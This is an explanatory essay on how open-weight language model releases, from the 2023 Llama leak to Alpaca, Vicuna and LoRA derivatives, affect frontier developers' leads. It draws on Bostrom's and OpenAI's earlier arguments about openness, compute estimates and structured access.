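# Open-weight AI releases and the lead of frontier developers, from the Llama leak to Qwen and DeepSeek

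## What released weights give a rival developer

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in its network affects the units after it. A developer finds these numbers through training, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The finished weights are a set of files. A model is closed if the company keeps these files on its own servers and sells access through a product or an API (an interface through which other software sends the model requests). It is open-weight if the company puts the files online for anyone to download.

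In March 2023 the weights of Llama, a family of models from Meta, leaked online. Since then Meta, Mistral in France, several Chinese companies and OpenAI have deliberately published weights. Any rival can continue training such a model from where its developer stopped, without paying for the original training. Some writers before 2023 thought that one project might pull far ahead of the rest, perhaps gaining a decisive lead, one large enough to give it lasting control over the outcome. No developer has pulled that far ahead, and open weights are one possible explanation. How much they could explain depends on what the released files contain and who can use them.

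### How a developer makes a model, and how a rival reuses it

Training runs in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts the weights after each batch so that the model predicts the next token a little better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and for most models so far it has been the most expensive stage. The result is a base model, which has learned a broad range of facts and patterns but tends to continue a question instead of answering it.

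All training after pretraining is called post-training. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, went through the usual steps. Meta's team first fine-tuned the base model on 27,540 examples, each a prompt with a good answer (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Annotators then compared more than a million pairs of answers, and the team used their choices to train reward models to predict which answer a person would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chat model wrote answers, a reward model scored them, and the team adjusted the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In newer models, the reward often comes from a check with a definite result, such as whether a program passes its tests.

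A rival that downloads the weights and continues the training produces a derivative. In distillation, the rival instead trains its own model on another model's outputs. This doesn't require the weights, so it also works on a closed model as long as the owner keeps supplying answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. The report adds that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, since it needs a better model to exist already.

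Calling a downloadable model open-source usually overstates what its developer has shared. Open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild and change it, under a licence that places few conditions on users. Most developers of open-weight models keep back the training data and training code, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without them. Meta's Llama releases include code for running the models but not for training them, and the licence carries restrictions. Such restrictions are hard to enforce. The paper cites the alleged use of Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms forbid. A developer also cannot take the weights back once other people have copies. A closed developer that lets customers fine-tune its model through an API can still withdraw access, because the customers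 never hold the weights.

### What the files contain and what they leave out

The most valuable thing a rival gets from released weights is the result of pre-training. Touvron and colleagues wrote that other companies would not have to bear the pre-training cost again because Meta had published their models. Many developers also publish a post-trained version, as Meta did with Llama 2-Chat, which gives rivals the result of the publisher's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well.

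A developer that releases weights also discloses the model's architecture, since nobody can run the weights without knowing how many layers the network has and how they connect. An engineer at a competing firm can then copy the good design choices into their own model.

The rival can also use the downloaded model as a teacher for distillation, and nobody can revoke its access. A developer who distils from a closed model has to pay the seller's prices and stay within its usage limits, and the seller can close the account. With the weights on its own machines, the developer can generate as many answers as its chips allow. It also sees the probability that the model assigns to every possible next token, whereas an API typically returns only the chosen text, sometimes with a few of the most likely alternatives. Meta did a simple form of distillation with its own 70-billion-parameter model. The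 team sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the best, and fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 models on them.

Composer 2, a recent derivative of an open-weight model, illustrates what the released files leave out. Cursor, a San Francisco company that sells a code editor with built-in AI, released the coding model in March 2026. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor research team, 2026) explains that the company compared candidate base models on coding knowledge and running costs, among other things, and chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them to process each token. Cursor relied on more than the released files. According to a Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Cursor used the model through another company's hosted platform, Fireworks AI, under a commercial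 agreement.

| Missing from the download | What Cursor used for Composer 2 |
|---|---|
| Training data | A large mix of text, most of it code, for further pre-training |
| The full recipe | Three phases of further pre-training, then a reinforcement-learning method adapted from published work |
| Chips for training and serving | Nvidia B300 chips and Fireworks AI's hosted platform |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Simulated coding sessions with the same tools as the real editor |
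| Staff | An in-house research team |
| Customers | Programmers who already used the editor |

A company can buy some of these. It can rent chips, though the bill is large because Kimi K2.5's weights alone fill about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. Environments are harder to get. An environment for coding practice needs a codebase, an isolated place to run programs and a way to score the result, and Cursor's team designed theirs to match the way people use the editor. The company's engineers also supplied the tasks for its internal benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) from their own working sessions. A laboratory with the same downloaded weights but no such product would have had to invent all of this.

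The missing training data and recipe begin to matter when the publisher starts training a successor. A recipient can extend the model it has but cannot use the old files to make the successor, so it must wait for the next release or pay for its own pre-training. Recipients also withhold information. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor built the next version, Composer 2.5, on the same Kimi weights and has not disclosed the data it added.

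### How much computation a download saves

There is a standard rule for estimating the computation in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, takes about 6 operations per weight for each token. The forward pass, which processes the token, takes 2 because it multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes about 4 because, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weight coding model, explains, it computes one set of corrections for the weights and another for the inputs. The estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones in the text, which adds roughly 4 percent for a model with the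 size and text window of Llama 2-70B.

Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

Training Llama 2 70B took 1,720,320 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of models, lists its training compute as 8.1 × 10²³ floating-point operations.

Now suppose that a rival downloads the model and fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens. That is about what Meta's 27,540 examples would come to in two passes, if each ran to some 900 tokens:

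6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

Fine-tuning would have taken 40,000 times less compute than pre-training. At the efficiency of Meta's run, that is 43 hours of chip time, although the rival would have to spread the work over several chips because one A100 cannot hold the model. This estimate assumes 900 tokens per example, but even if every example had filled the 4,096-token window, fine-tuning would have taken about 9,000 times less compute than pre-training. Training a reward model once on Meta's preference data would have taken on the order of a thousandth of the compute used for pre-training.

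Large-scale reinforcement learning narrows the ratio. The model has to generate its own training text, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, on top of the usual 6 for training on it. Some set-ups also use a reward model to score the text and a value model to estimate how well an answer is going. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts the passes through both. If each is as large as the model being trained, the total is at least 12 operations per parameter for each token, double the usual 6. The number of tokens matters more than this doubling. Cursor's method samples a group of attempts at each problem, and a single attempt at a hard task can take hundreds of steps.

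Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training, as reported in Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. By his account, Cursor used three times as much computation as the base model had required, while the fine-tuner in the Llama example used a forty-thousandth as much as its base model had. For Composer 2.5, the newsletter Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) put Cursor's share at 85 percent. Neither figure comes with a published calculation. Robinson gave his figure after an outside developer had found a reference to Kimi in Cursor's software. The launch announcement had not mentioned Kimi, so the company had a motive to stress its own contribution.

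Even so, the absolute amount of computation saved has grown. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about seven times its estimate for Llama 2-70B, and Cursor did not have to repeat that work. A good base model also makes later training more productive. Cursor's team gave three versions of a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family different amounts of further pre-training, then trained each version with the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pre-training earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning.

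### Lag, score gap and the cap that a release sets

The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached on a given date. Another model's distance behind it can be measured in points or in time. The score gap is the difference in points between the two on the same day, on one benchmark or on an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The lag is the time since the frontier first reached the trailing model's current score.

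When the frontier advances faster, the same lag in months corresponds to a wider gap in points. Epoch AI, which found an average lag of about four months for the first part of 2026, measures lag slightly differently from the definition above. It counts back to the most recent date on which the best model was not significantly better than the open-weight one, so its lag is shorter when the frontier did not advance for a while before a jump.

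Published weights do not get worse. Anyone who can run and adapt them has a model at least that good from the day of release, and the most by which such a developer can trail is

cap on lag = the model's lag at release + the time since release

Suppose a leader's closed model is the first to score 100, on 1 January, and on 1 May another company publishes weights that also score 100. The leader first reaches 120 on 1 August, and on the following 1 January someone publishes weights that match that score.

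| Date | Frontier | Best open weights | Cap on lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 100 | none | none | none |
| 1 May | 108 | 100 | 4 months | 8 |
| 1 September | 120 | 100 | 8 months | 20 |
| Next 1 January | 130 | 120 | 5 months | 10 |

A developer whose own best model was two years behind on 30 April could be four months behind the next day by downloading the weights. Unless it improved on the download, it would be eight months behind by September and, without the second release, twelve months behind by the new year. A single release therefore narrows the gap only temporarily, and keeping the cap low requires a steady supply of new ones.

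The recipient does not catch up with the leader anywhere in the table. The published model was already behind when it was released, and the leader continues to develop its own. A derivative can outperform its base model, especially in a narrow field. Cursor's team reported coding scores comparable to those of the best available systems, though they ran the tests in their own software and wrote one of the benchmarks. The comparison also covers only public models. Leading companies do not always release their most capable models, so a rival may be further behind than any index can show.

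### Three leads that a release may affect

Whether a release changes anything for a company depends on where that company already stands. For example, a near-leader might train its own large models and trail the frontier leader by four months, while a laggard trails the leader by two years. If the near-leader publishes its weights, it still trails the leader by four months. But the laggard can now have a model as good as the near-leader's, which eliminates whatever part of the near-leader's twenty-month advantage came from the model itself. The release doesn't change who has the customers and chips.

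The leader's advantage over the near-leader matters most for the old expectation of a runaway project, and it is the advantage that open weights are least able to reduce. A near-leader has little reason to start from a published model weaker than its own. It might learn something from the architecture, but so might the leader, which can download the same files. To shorten this lead directly, somebody would have to publish a model better than the near-leader's best, and the developers most able to do that have the most to lose by it.

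One country's lead over another is the gap between the best developer in each, so the effect of a release on that lead depends on the publisher's country. Suppose the leader and a near-leader four months behind it are both in country A, while the best developer in country B is ten months behind the leader. If the near-leader publishes its weights, developers in B can use its model, and A's lead shrinks from ten months to four. If the near-leader is instead in B, A's lead is already four months and publication doesn't change it, but developers further behind in both countries gain. Composer 2, an American company's product built on a Chinese company's weights, is an example of the second case.

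## 2014 to 2022: the expectation that leading labs would keep their weights closed

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the basis for the old expectation of a runaway project in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which he called the takeoff, with how far the leading project would be ahead of the next one. If the takeoff lasted days or weeks, a leader only a few months ahead would almost certainly finish before anyone else began. If it lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. In between, the outcome would depend on the size of the lead. Bostrom thought a quick takeoff was more likely.

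To judge how large such gaps usually are, he looked at earlier races. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb about four years after the United States, while the first American satellite followed Sputnik by only four months. He also noted that followers can shrink the lead by copying the leader's ideas, especially where the leader cannot protect them. The gap therefore depends partly on what the leader gives away.

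The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already disagreed about the effects of sharing between AI projects in a 2008 debate on Hanson's blog. Hanson expected projects that traded software and accumulated knowledge to outgrow any project that worked alone, so no project would get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky replied that AI systems with different designs could use little from one another. Published weights avoid this difficulty because the recipient gets the whole system, including what it has learned.

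### How openness tightens a race

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), took up the question of sharing directly. By openness he meant publishing source code, algorithms and scientific insights as promptly as possible. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already did a good deal of this. His argument that more of it would tighten the race goes in steps:

1. Developers differ in capability because they have different algorithms, computing power and data.
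2. If they all publish their algorithms and code, mainly computing power and data still separate them.
3. Many countries have computing power and money can buy more of it, so one company is less likely to control most of it than to find a critical algorithm alone.
4. More developers therefore stay near the state of the art until the final stage.
5. A leader with close rivals cannot slow down for safety without losing the lead, and in a large enough group at least one developer would probably go ahead without safeguards.

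Bostrom gave two examples of the last step: making a system safe might take another six months after everything else works, or the safe version might run a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A leader far ahead could accept the delay or the slower system, at least for a while, but one with rivals close behind might lose its place to a less careful team.

The argument depends heavily on step 3. If a few companies own most of the useful chips, they remain far ahead of everyone else even when algorithms are published. Bostrom allowed for this by saying that the effect of publishing on who gains influence depends on whether hardware or ideas are the bottleneck. He did not discuss trained weights as a separate thing to publish, though a developer that releases them also shares what its computing power and data have produced.

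Secrecy also favours large groups over small ones, for a reason that Bostrom sketched in a note. Suppose that an AI requires *k* key ideas and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. After *y* years a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability

p = 1 − e^(−ry)

and a group of *n* researchers has found it with probability

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

The group's chance of having all the ideas is (q/p)^k times the lone researcher's. With ten people in the group and ry = 0.1, p is about 0.095 and q about 0.63. The group is then 6.6 times as likely to succeed if everyone publishes and only one idea is missing, and about 290 times as likely if each side has to find three ideas for itself. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it helps to distinguish a lead over smaller developers from a lead over equals. In the model, closure gives a large developer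 a big advantage over a small one, but neither of two developers of equal size has a better chance, however many ideas they keep secret.

Some people wanted a tight race. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said in a 2015 interview quoted by Bostrom that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could hold power over the rest. *Should AI Be Open*, an essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, opposed this view. It argued that if a careful team published its designs before doing its safety work, anyone could run them, and the most careless person in the world would decide how fast AI advanced. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) reported that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness, and many feared both concentrated power and reckless competitors.

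Bostrom agreed that openness would make it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of AI. He still thought it would increase the risk of catastrophe on balance, mainly because the leading developer would lose the ability to pause. These arguments were not a forecast that companies would become closed. He noted that a project could publish freely while advanced AI was far off and stop later, since its early results would have spread by then, but a project that keeps this option has not credibly promised to share the final product.

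### OpenAI closes in stages

OpenAI shared its work openly at first and became more closed later. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be as widely and evenly distributed as possible. The announcement did not mention trained models, but OpenAI released the weights of its first large language model, GPT-1, in 2018.

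OpenAI qualified its promise of openness before it had any model worth withholding. On an early mission page, from when it employed 60 people, it said that it would not keep information private for private benefit, but that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping some technologies private on safety grounds. It went further in the OpenAI Charter of 2018. It was then publishing most of its research, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in the future. In the Charter, OpenAI also shared Bostrom's worry about a race late in development that left no time for precautions. To address this, it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. It did not present reduced publishing as a way to stay ahead.

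GPT-2 was the first major case in which OpenAI applied that passage. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI published only a much smaller version. It withheld the large model's weights, the training data and the training code. Its stated reason was that people could use the model to produce fake news, spam, abusive posts and impersonations in bulk. OpenAI quoted the Charter and described the decision as an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but said that withholding it would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

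OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, says the pauses allowed time to study the risks and benefits of each size before releasing the next. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. When OpenAI announced the full release, it cited the small gain in credibility over the 774-million version as a reason to go ahead. It had also found no strong evidence of misuse, and people determined to build such models could do so without its help.

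After OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, restraint among several groups lasted about half a year. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its six-month review, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Some groups that could have undercut the delay followed it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, decided against releasing the large GPT-2, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of its own model, Grover. Later in August, though, two recent graduates of Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy they had trained themselves. In October, Google published the weights of T5, a language model with up to 11 billion parameters.

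With GPT-3 OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its main language models. The model had 175 billion parameters, and outsiders could reach it only through the API that OpenAI (2020) launched on 11 June. The company gave three reasons in its list of questions and answers:

- Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so expensive to run that few organisations apart from large companies could have used the weights. An API would let smaller businesses benefit.
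- OpenAI could cut off a harmful use of the API, but it could never withdraw a model that people had downloaded.

Money was a new reason for keeping weights closed, and OpenAI listed it first. The company had created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, in which Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that some observers were sceptical of the safety explanation, because the secrecy began just as the models became economically useful. The timing fits both motives, since a more useful model is also more useful to spammers. OpenAI did continue to publish the weights of some other models, including CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech, but neither competed with the product it sold. OpenAI (2024) cited both in a submission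 to the US government as evidence of its support for open releases.

OpenAI's closure was also partial. Its research paper on GPT-3 described the architecture, the size of the model and the main sources of its training text, so a rival could copy much of the method. What the rival still had to do was train the model. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, which by the standard estimate comes to

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations

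A competitor that downloaded the weights could have skipped that computation and the engineering needed to run it on thousands of chips. In September 2020 OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which gave Microsoft more than API access.

### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, a governance researcher, turned OpenAI's practice into a general proposal. In *Structured access* (2022), he described how people could use an AI system while the developer keeps control of it. The developer limits what people may do with the system and must stop them from getting round the limits by modifying or reconstructing the model. His main example was GPT-3. OpenAI banned certain uses, such as targeted political advertising, monitored how customers used the model, and could close their accounts.

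The main argument for keeping weights closed is that it lets developers reverse their decisions. A developer often learns about a technology's harms only after so many people depend on it that nobody can undo the harm. A developer that monitors how people use its API may notice the harm earlier, while it can still restrict access.

In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of the paper, Shevlane also opposed complete secrecy. He wrote that developers had not shared many of the previous year's most capable models at all, so outside researchers could not check their safety. He proposed giving such researchers deeper access than paying customers, for example to copies of a model from different stages of training. They might also submit programs to analyse the model's internal workings without receiving its weights. A neutral third party, rather than the developer, could decide which uses to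 permit.

Structured access has a weakness that OpenAI had already encountered with GPT-2. One developer's rules prevent a harmful use only while no comparable model is available without them. A developer close behind the leader therefore weakens the leader's controls by publishing its own weights, even if the leader's weights never leak. Shevlane named a competitive edge as one reason for companies to keep their models private. This gave companies an incentive to follow OpenAI whether or not they shared its concerns, though a weaker one if they had no popular API to protect.

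### Open models before Llama

Several groups published large models anyway. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, formed in 2020 to build an open counterpart to GPT-3 and trained its models on chips that companies lent it. Meta followed in May 2022 with OPT-175B, which it built to GPT-3's size so that researchers could study such a model directly. Two months later, BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, released BLOOM. It trained the model on a French public supercomputer, using text in 46 human languages.

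| Model | Release | Parameters | Who could obtain the weights | Time since the launch of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone, including businesses | 12 months |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone, including businesses | 20 months |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | Approved researchers, for non-commercial use | 23 months |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone who accepted a list of forbidden uses | 25 months |

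The models with the most permissive terms were much smaller than GPT-3. EleutherAI trained GPT-J with about a twentieth of the computation used for GPT-3. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday common sense, GPT-J scored 66 percent, close to the 67 percent of a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The full GPT-3, launched a year earlier, scored 79 percent, so GPT-J was more than a year behind on this test. GPT-NeoX-20B also fell short of the full GPT-3, scoring about 71 percent.

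OPT-175B came closest, and Meta's team found it roughly comparable to the original GPT-3, a lag of almost two years. By then OpenAI was selling versions of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. In late 2022 Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested 30 models for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* and found that the open ones, including OPT-175B and BLOOM, consistently trailed the best of the others. One of OpenAI's instruction-following models had the highest accuracy overall. The Stanford team warned that the gap could grow or shrink as new models appeared. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, was larger than any of these, but Google had only described it in a paper.

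OPT-175B is also the closest precedent for Llama. Meta had the chips and staff to train at GPT-3's scale, and it published a detailed log of the problems its engineers met. But its licence barred commercial rivals from using the largest model. Meta used a similar application process for Llama in February 2023, until the weights leaked.

### Claims that later events can test

Before 2023, people made few explicit predictions about weights in writing. The four claims below restate their expectations so that readers can check them against later releases.

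| Date | Claim | Who held it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | The leader will keep its best weights closed | OpenAI, about its own future publishing | A leader publishes its best model |
| 2019–2022 | Near-leaders will close too | Implied by OpenAI and Shevlane | A near-leader keeps publishing its best models |
| 2017 | Closure will preserve a lead | Implied by Bostrom | Rivals stay close to a closed leader without using published weights |
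| 2020–2022 | Free models will stay far behind | Implied by OpenAI and Shevlane | Open-weight models come within a few months of the frontier |

Only OpenAI's expectation about itself was explicit. The Charter covers publishing in general, and the GPT-2 announcement applied it to weights and said that the concerns behind it might grow. The evidence that near-leaders were expected to keep their weights closed is weaker. OpenAI hoped that developers would agree on publication norms, and in August 2019 it called coordination difficult but possible. Shevlane described structured access as an "emerging paradigm". Both wanted other companies to adopt these practices, but neither predicted that they would.

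The third claim reverses Bostrom's argument. He held that openness removes differences between developers, which suggests that secrecy would preserve them. But if labs kept only their weights secret, published methods, departing staff and independent discovery would still help others catch up, and OpenAI itself expected others to reproduce GPT-2. Hanson's 2008 view contradicts the claim more directly, since he expected those who shared to outpace those who did not.

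The fourth claim rests on cost. OpenAI argued that few outsiders could afford to run models like GPT-3, and Shevlane wrote that academics were falling behind because they lacked industry's computing power. Neither quantified how far behind free models would stay. Both arguments apply to volunteers and universities, who had to borrow chips or win time on a public machine, but they have little bearing on a company that can pay for its own training runs and chooses to give away the resulting models.

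No one in these debates forecast that a large company just behind the leaders would repeatedly release its models' weights, on terms that let other companies build products with them. Bostrom came close to this idea when he noted that a software firm might give its programs away to raise demand for its paid services. He used this to explain why some innovation would survive in an open regime, but he did not apply it to the companies racing to build the most capable AI.

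## February to June 2023: the Llama leak and the first cheap derivatives

Meta announced Llama on 24 February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The models came in four sizes, and even the largest had little more than a third of GPT-3's parameters. Outsiders wanted the weights because the models were small enough to run cheaply and unusually good for their size, since Meta had trained them for far longer than was standard.

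### Small models, long training

Researchers at DeepMind had found in 2022 that a developer with a fixed amount of computation gets the best model by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *LLaMA* that this rule leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model takes longer to train to a given level of performance but is cheaper to run. Meta's team therefore trained its smaller models on far more tokens than DeepMind recommended, and the 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

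| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Chip-hours (A100) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | not comparable | 43.9 |
| Llama 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 82,432 | 35.1 |
| Llama 13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 135,168 | 46.9 |
| Llama 33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 530,432 | 57.8 |
| Llama 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 1,022,362 | 63.4 |

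The 13-billion-parameter Llama beat GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25 percent. It also beat GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense tests for which both had scores. On HellaSwag the two were almost level, with Llama at 79.2 percent and GPT-3 at 78.9. By the standard estimate, training Llama 13B took 7.8 × 10²² operations, about a quarter of what GPT-3 had needed.

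At two bytes per parameter, Llama 13B takes up 26 gigabytes of memory, and Meta's team ran it on a single Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. A model of GPT-3's size takes up 350 gigabytes, so it needs a rack of such chips. This difference probably helps explain why the Llama weights spread so quickly. Few people had the hardware to run OPT-175B, which is as large as GPT-3 and which Meta had offered to researchers nine months earlier.

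Touvron and colleagues had trained Llama only on publicly available text, and they listed every source with its share. Two-thirds of the text came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They also briefly fine-tuned the largest model on instructions, which raised its MMLU score from 63.4 to 68.9, but they did not pursue this further.

Llama was behind the frontier. The paper reports an MMLU score of 77.4 for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that Epoch AI dates to March 2022. Even the fine-tuned Llama scored lower than this model, which was more than eleven months older and already available to outsiders through OpenAI's API.

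### From application form to torrent

Meta gave the weights to academics, public bodies and industry researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. The four models totalled about 235 gigabytes.

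Meta kept its application process. It told reporters that some people had tried to get around the process, but that the company still thought this way of releasing the model balanced responsibility and openness. It also sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies or download tools, but these had little effect on the torrent.

In June, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. The two led the Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology. In their letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked nine sets of questions, including how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to stop them from passing the weights on, and whether it had considered offering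 an API instead.

To illustrate their concern, the senators cited a request for a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money. ChatGPT refused to write it, but Llama, a base model that Meta had not trained to refuse anything, did. The senators accepted that access to a full model allows research and testing that closed systems do not readily permit, and that open models could keep a few corporations from dominating the field. They still thought that, for the time being, a company could respond to abuse better if it kept control of its model. Shevlane had made the same argument for structured access. Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download.

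### Alpaca: a $600 assistant

Llama still needed fine-tuning before it would reliably answer questions. On 13 March, ten days after the leak, a group at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a fine-tuned Llama for which an OpenAI model had written the training examples. The team worked in three steps:

1. They started from 175 tasks that people had written, each with an instruction and a good answer.
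2. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, a descendant of GPT-3, and asked it for new instructions and answers in the same style. This produced 52,000 examples and cost less than $500 in API fees.
3. They fine-tuned Llama 7B on the examples. This took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100.

Fine-tuning therefore took 24 chip-hours, while Meta had used about 3,400 times as many to pre-train the same model. At roughly $4 an hour, the rental price implied by the Stanford figures, pre-training would have cost about $340,000 for Llama 7B and over $4 million for Llama 65B.

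In a blind comparison of mostly short answers to everyday requests, the team's own students preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The team took its public demonstration offline within days, which the senators attributed to incorrect information and troubling responses.

Stanford could apply to Meta for the Llama weights, so Alpaca did not depend on the leak. But the team published its examples and training code, and with the leaked weights anyone could repeat the fine-tuning at home.

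### Vicuna and the 90 percent claim

A group led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed with Vicuna on 30 March. Instead of paying OpenAI for examples, the team collected about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. These were better than Alpaca's examples because real people had asked the questions and many of the conversations ran to several turns. Fine-tuning Llama 13B on them cost about $300.

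The Vicuna team claimed in its announcement that the model had more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. The team wrote 80 questions and gave GPT-4 pairs of answers, one from Vicuna and one from another model. GPT-4 scored each answer out of ten. In the comparison with ChatGPT, Vicuna's scores totaled 638 and ChatGPT's totaled 693, a ratio of 92 percent.

This ratio is hard to interpret as a share of ability. The original Llama 13B often failed to follow instructions at all, yet in a separate comparison on the same questions it scored 513 to Vicuna's 694, or 74 percent of Vicuna's score. If a model that weak can score so high, the scale has little room to show the difference between two fluent assistants. GPT-4 also graded without an answer key, so it could give a high score to a confident mistake. The team put an asterisk beside the 90 percent and called the evaluation non-scientific, but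 many people left out the asterisk when they repeated the number.

Both projects combined released weights with distillation. Meta's pre-training supplied nearly all of the knowledge and language ability, and OpenAI's models supplied examples of how an assistant should answer. Keeping the weights of GPT-3 and its successors closed did not stop others from training on their outputs. OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use those outputs to build competing models, but the company could do little about conversations that its users had already made public.

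### Training and running Llama at home

Training Alpaca still required eight expensive chips, because ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight. The training software must store each weight along with its latest correction and some running averages. With common settings, this takes about 16 bytes per weight, or over 100 gigabytes for Llama 7B.

Low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft had published in 2021, avoids most of this. A network's weights sit in large tables called matrices. The method leaves an original matrix W unchanged and learns an addition to it, which it builds by multiplying two thin matrices:

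new matrix = W + B × A

In Llama 7B, a typical W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. Here, 8 is the rank of the addition. A low rank limits what training can change, but it is often enough to alter how a model answers.

Within days of Alpaca's announcement, the programmer Eric Wang published Alpaca-LoRA, which applied low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. It trained 4.2 million parameters, about 0.06 percent of the total, in a few hours on one gaming graphics card. The method saves much more memory than computation. Training still runs each token through the whole model and passes corrections back through it, which takes about 4 operations per parameter for each token instead of the usual 6. The resulting file was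 only a few megabytes, so people could easily share it, and anyone who had Llama could add it to their copy.

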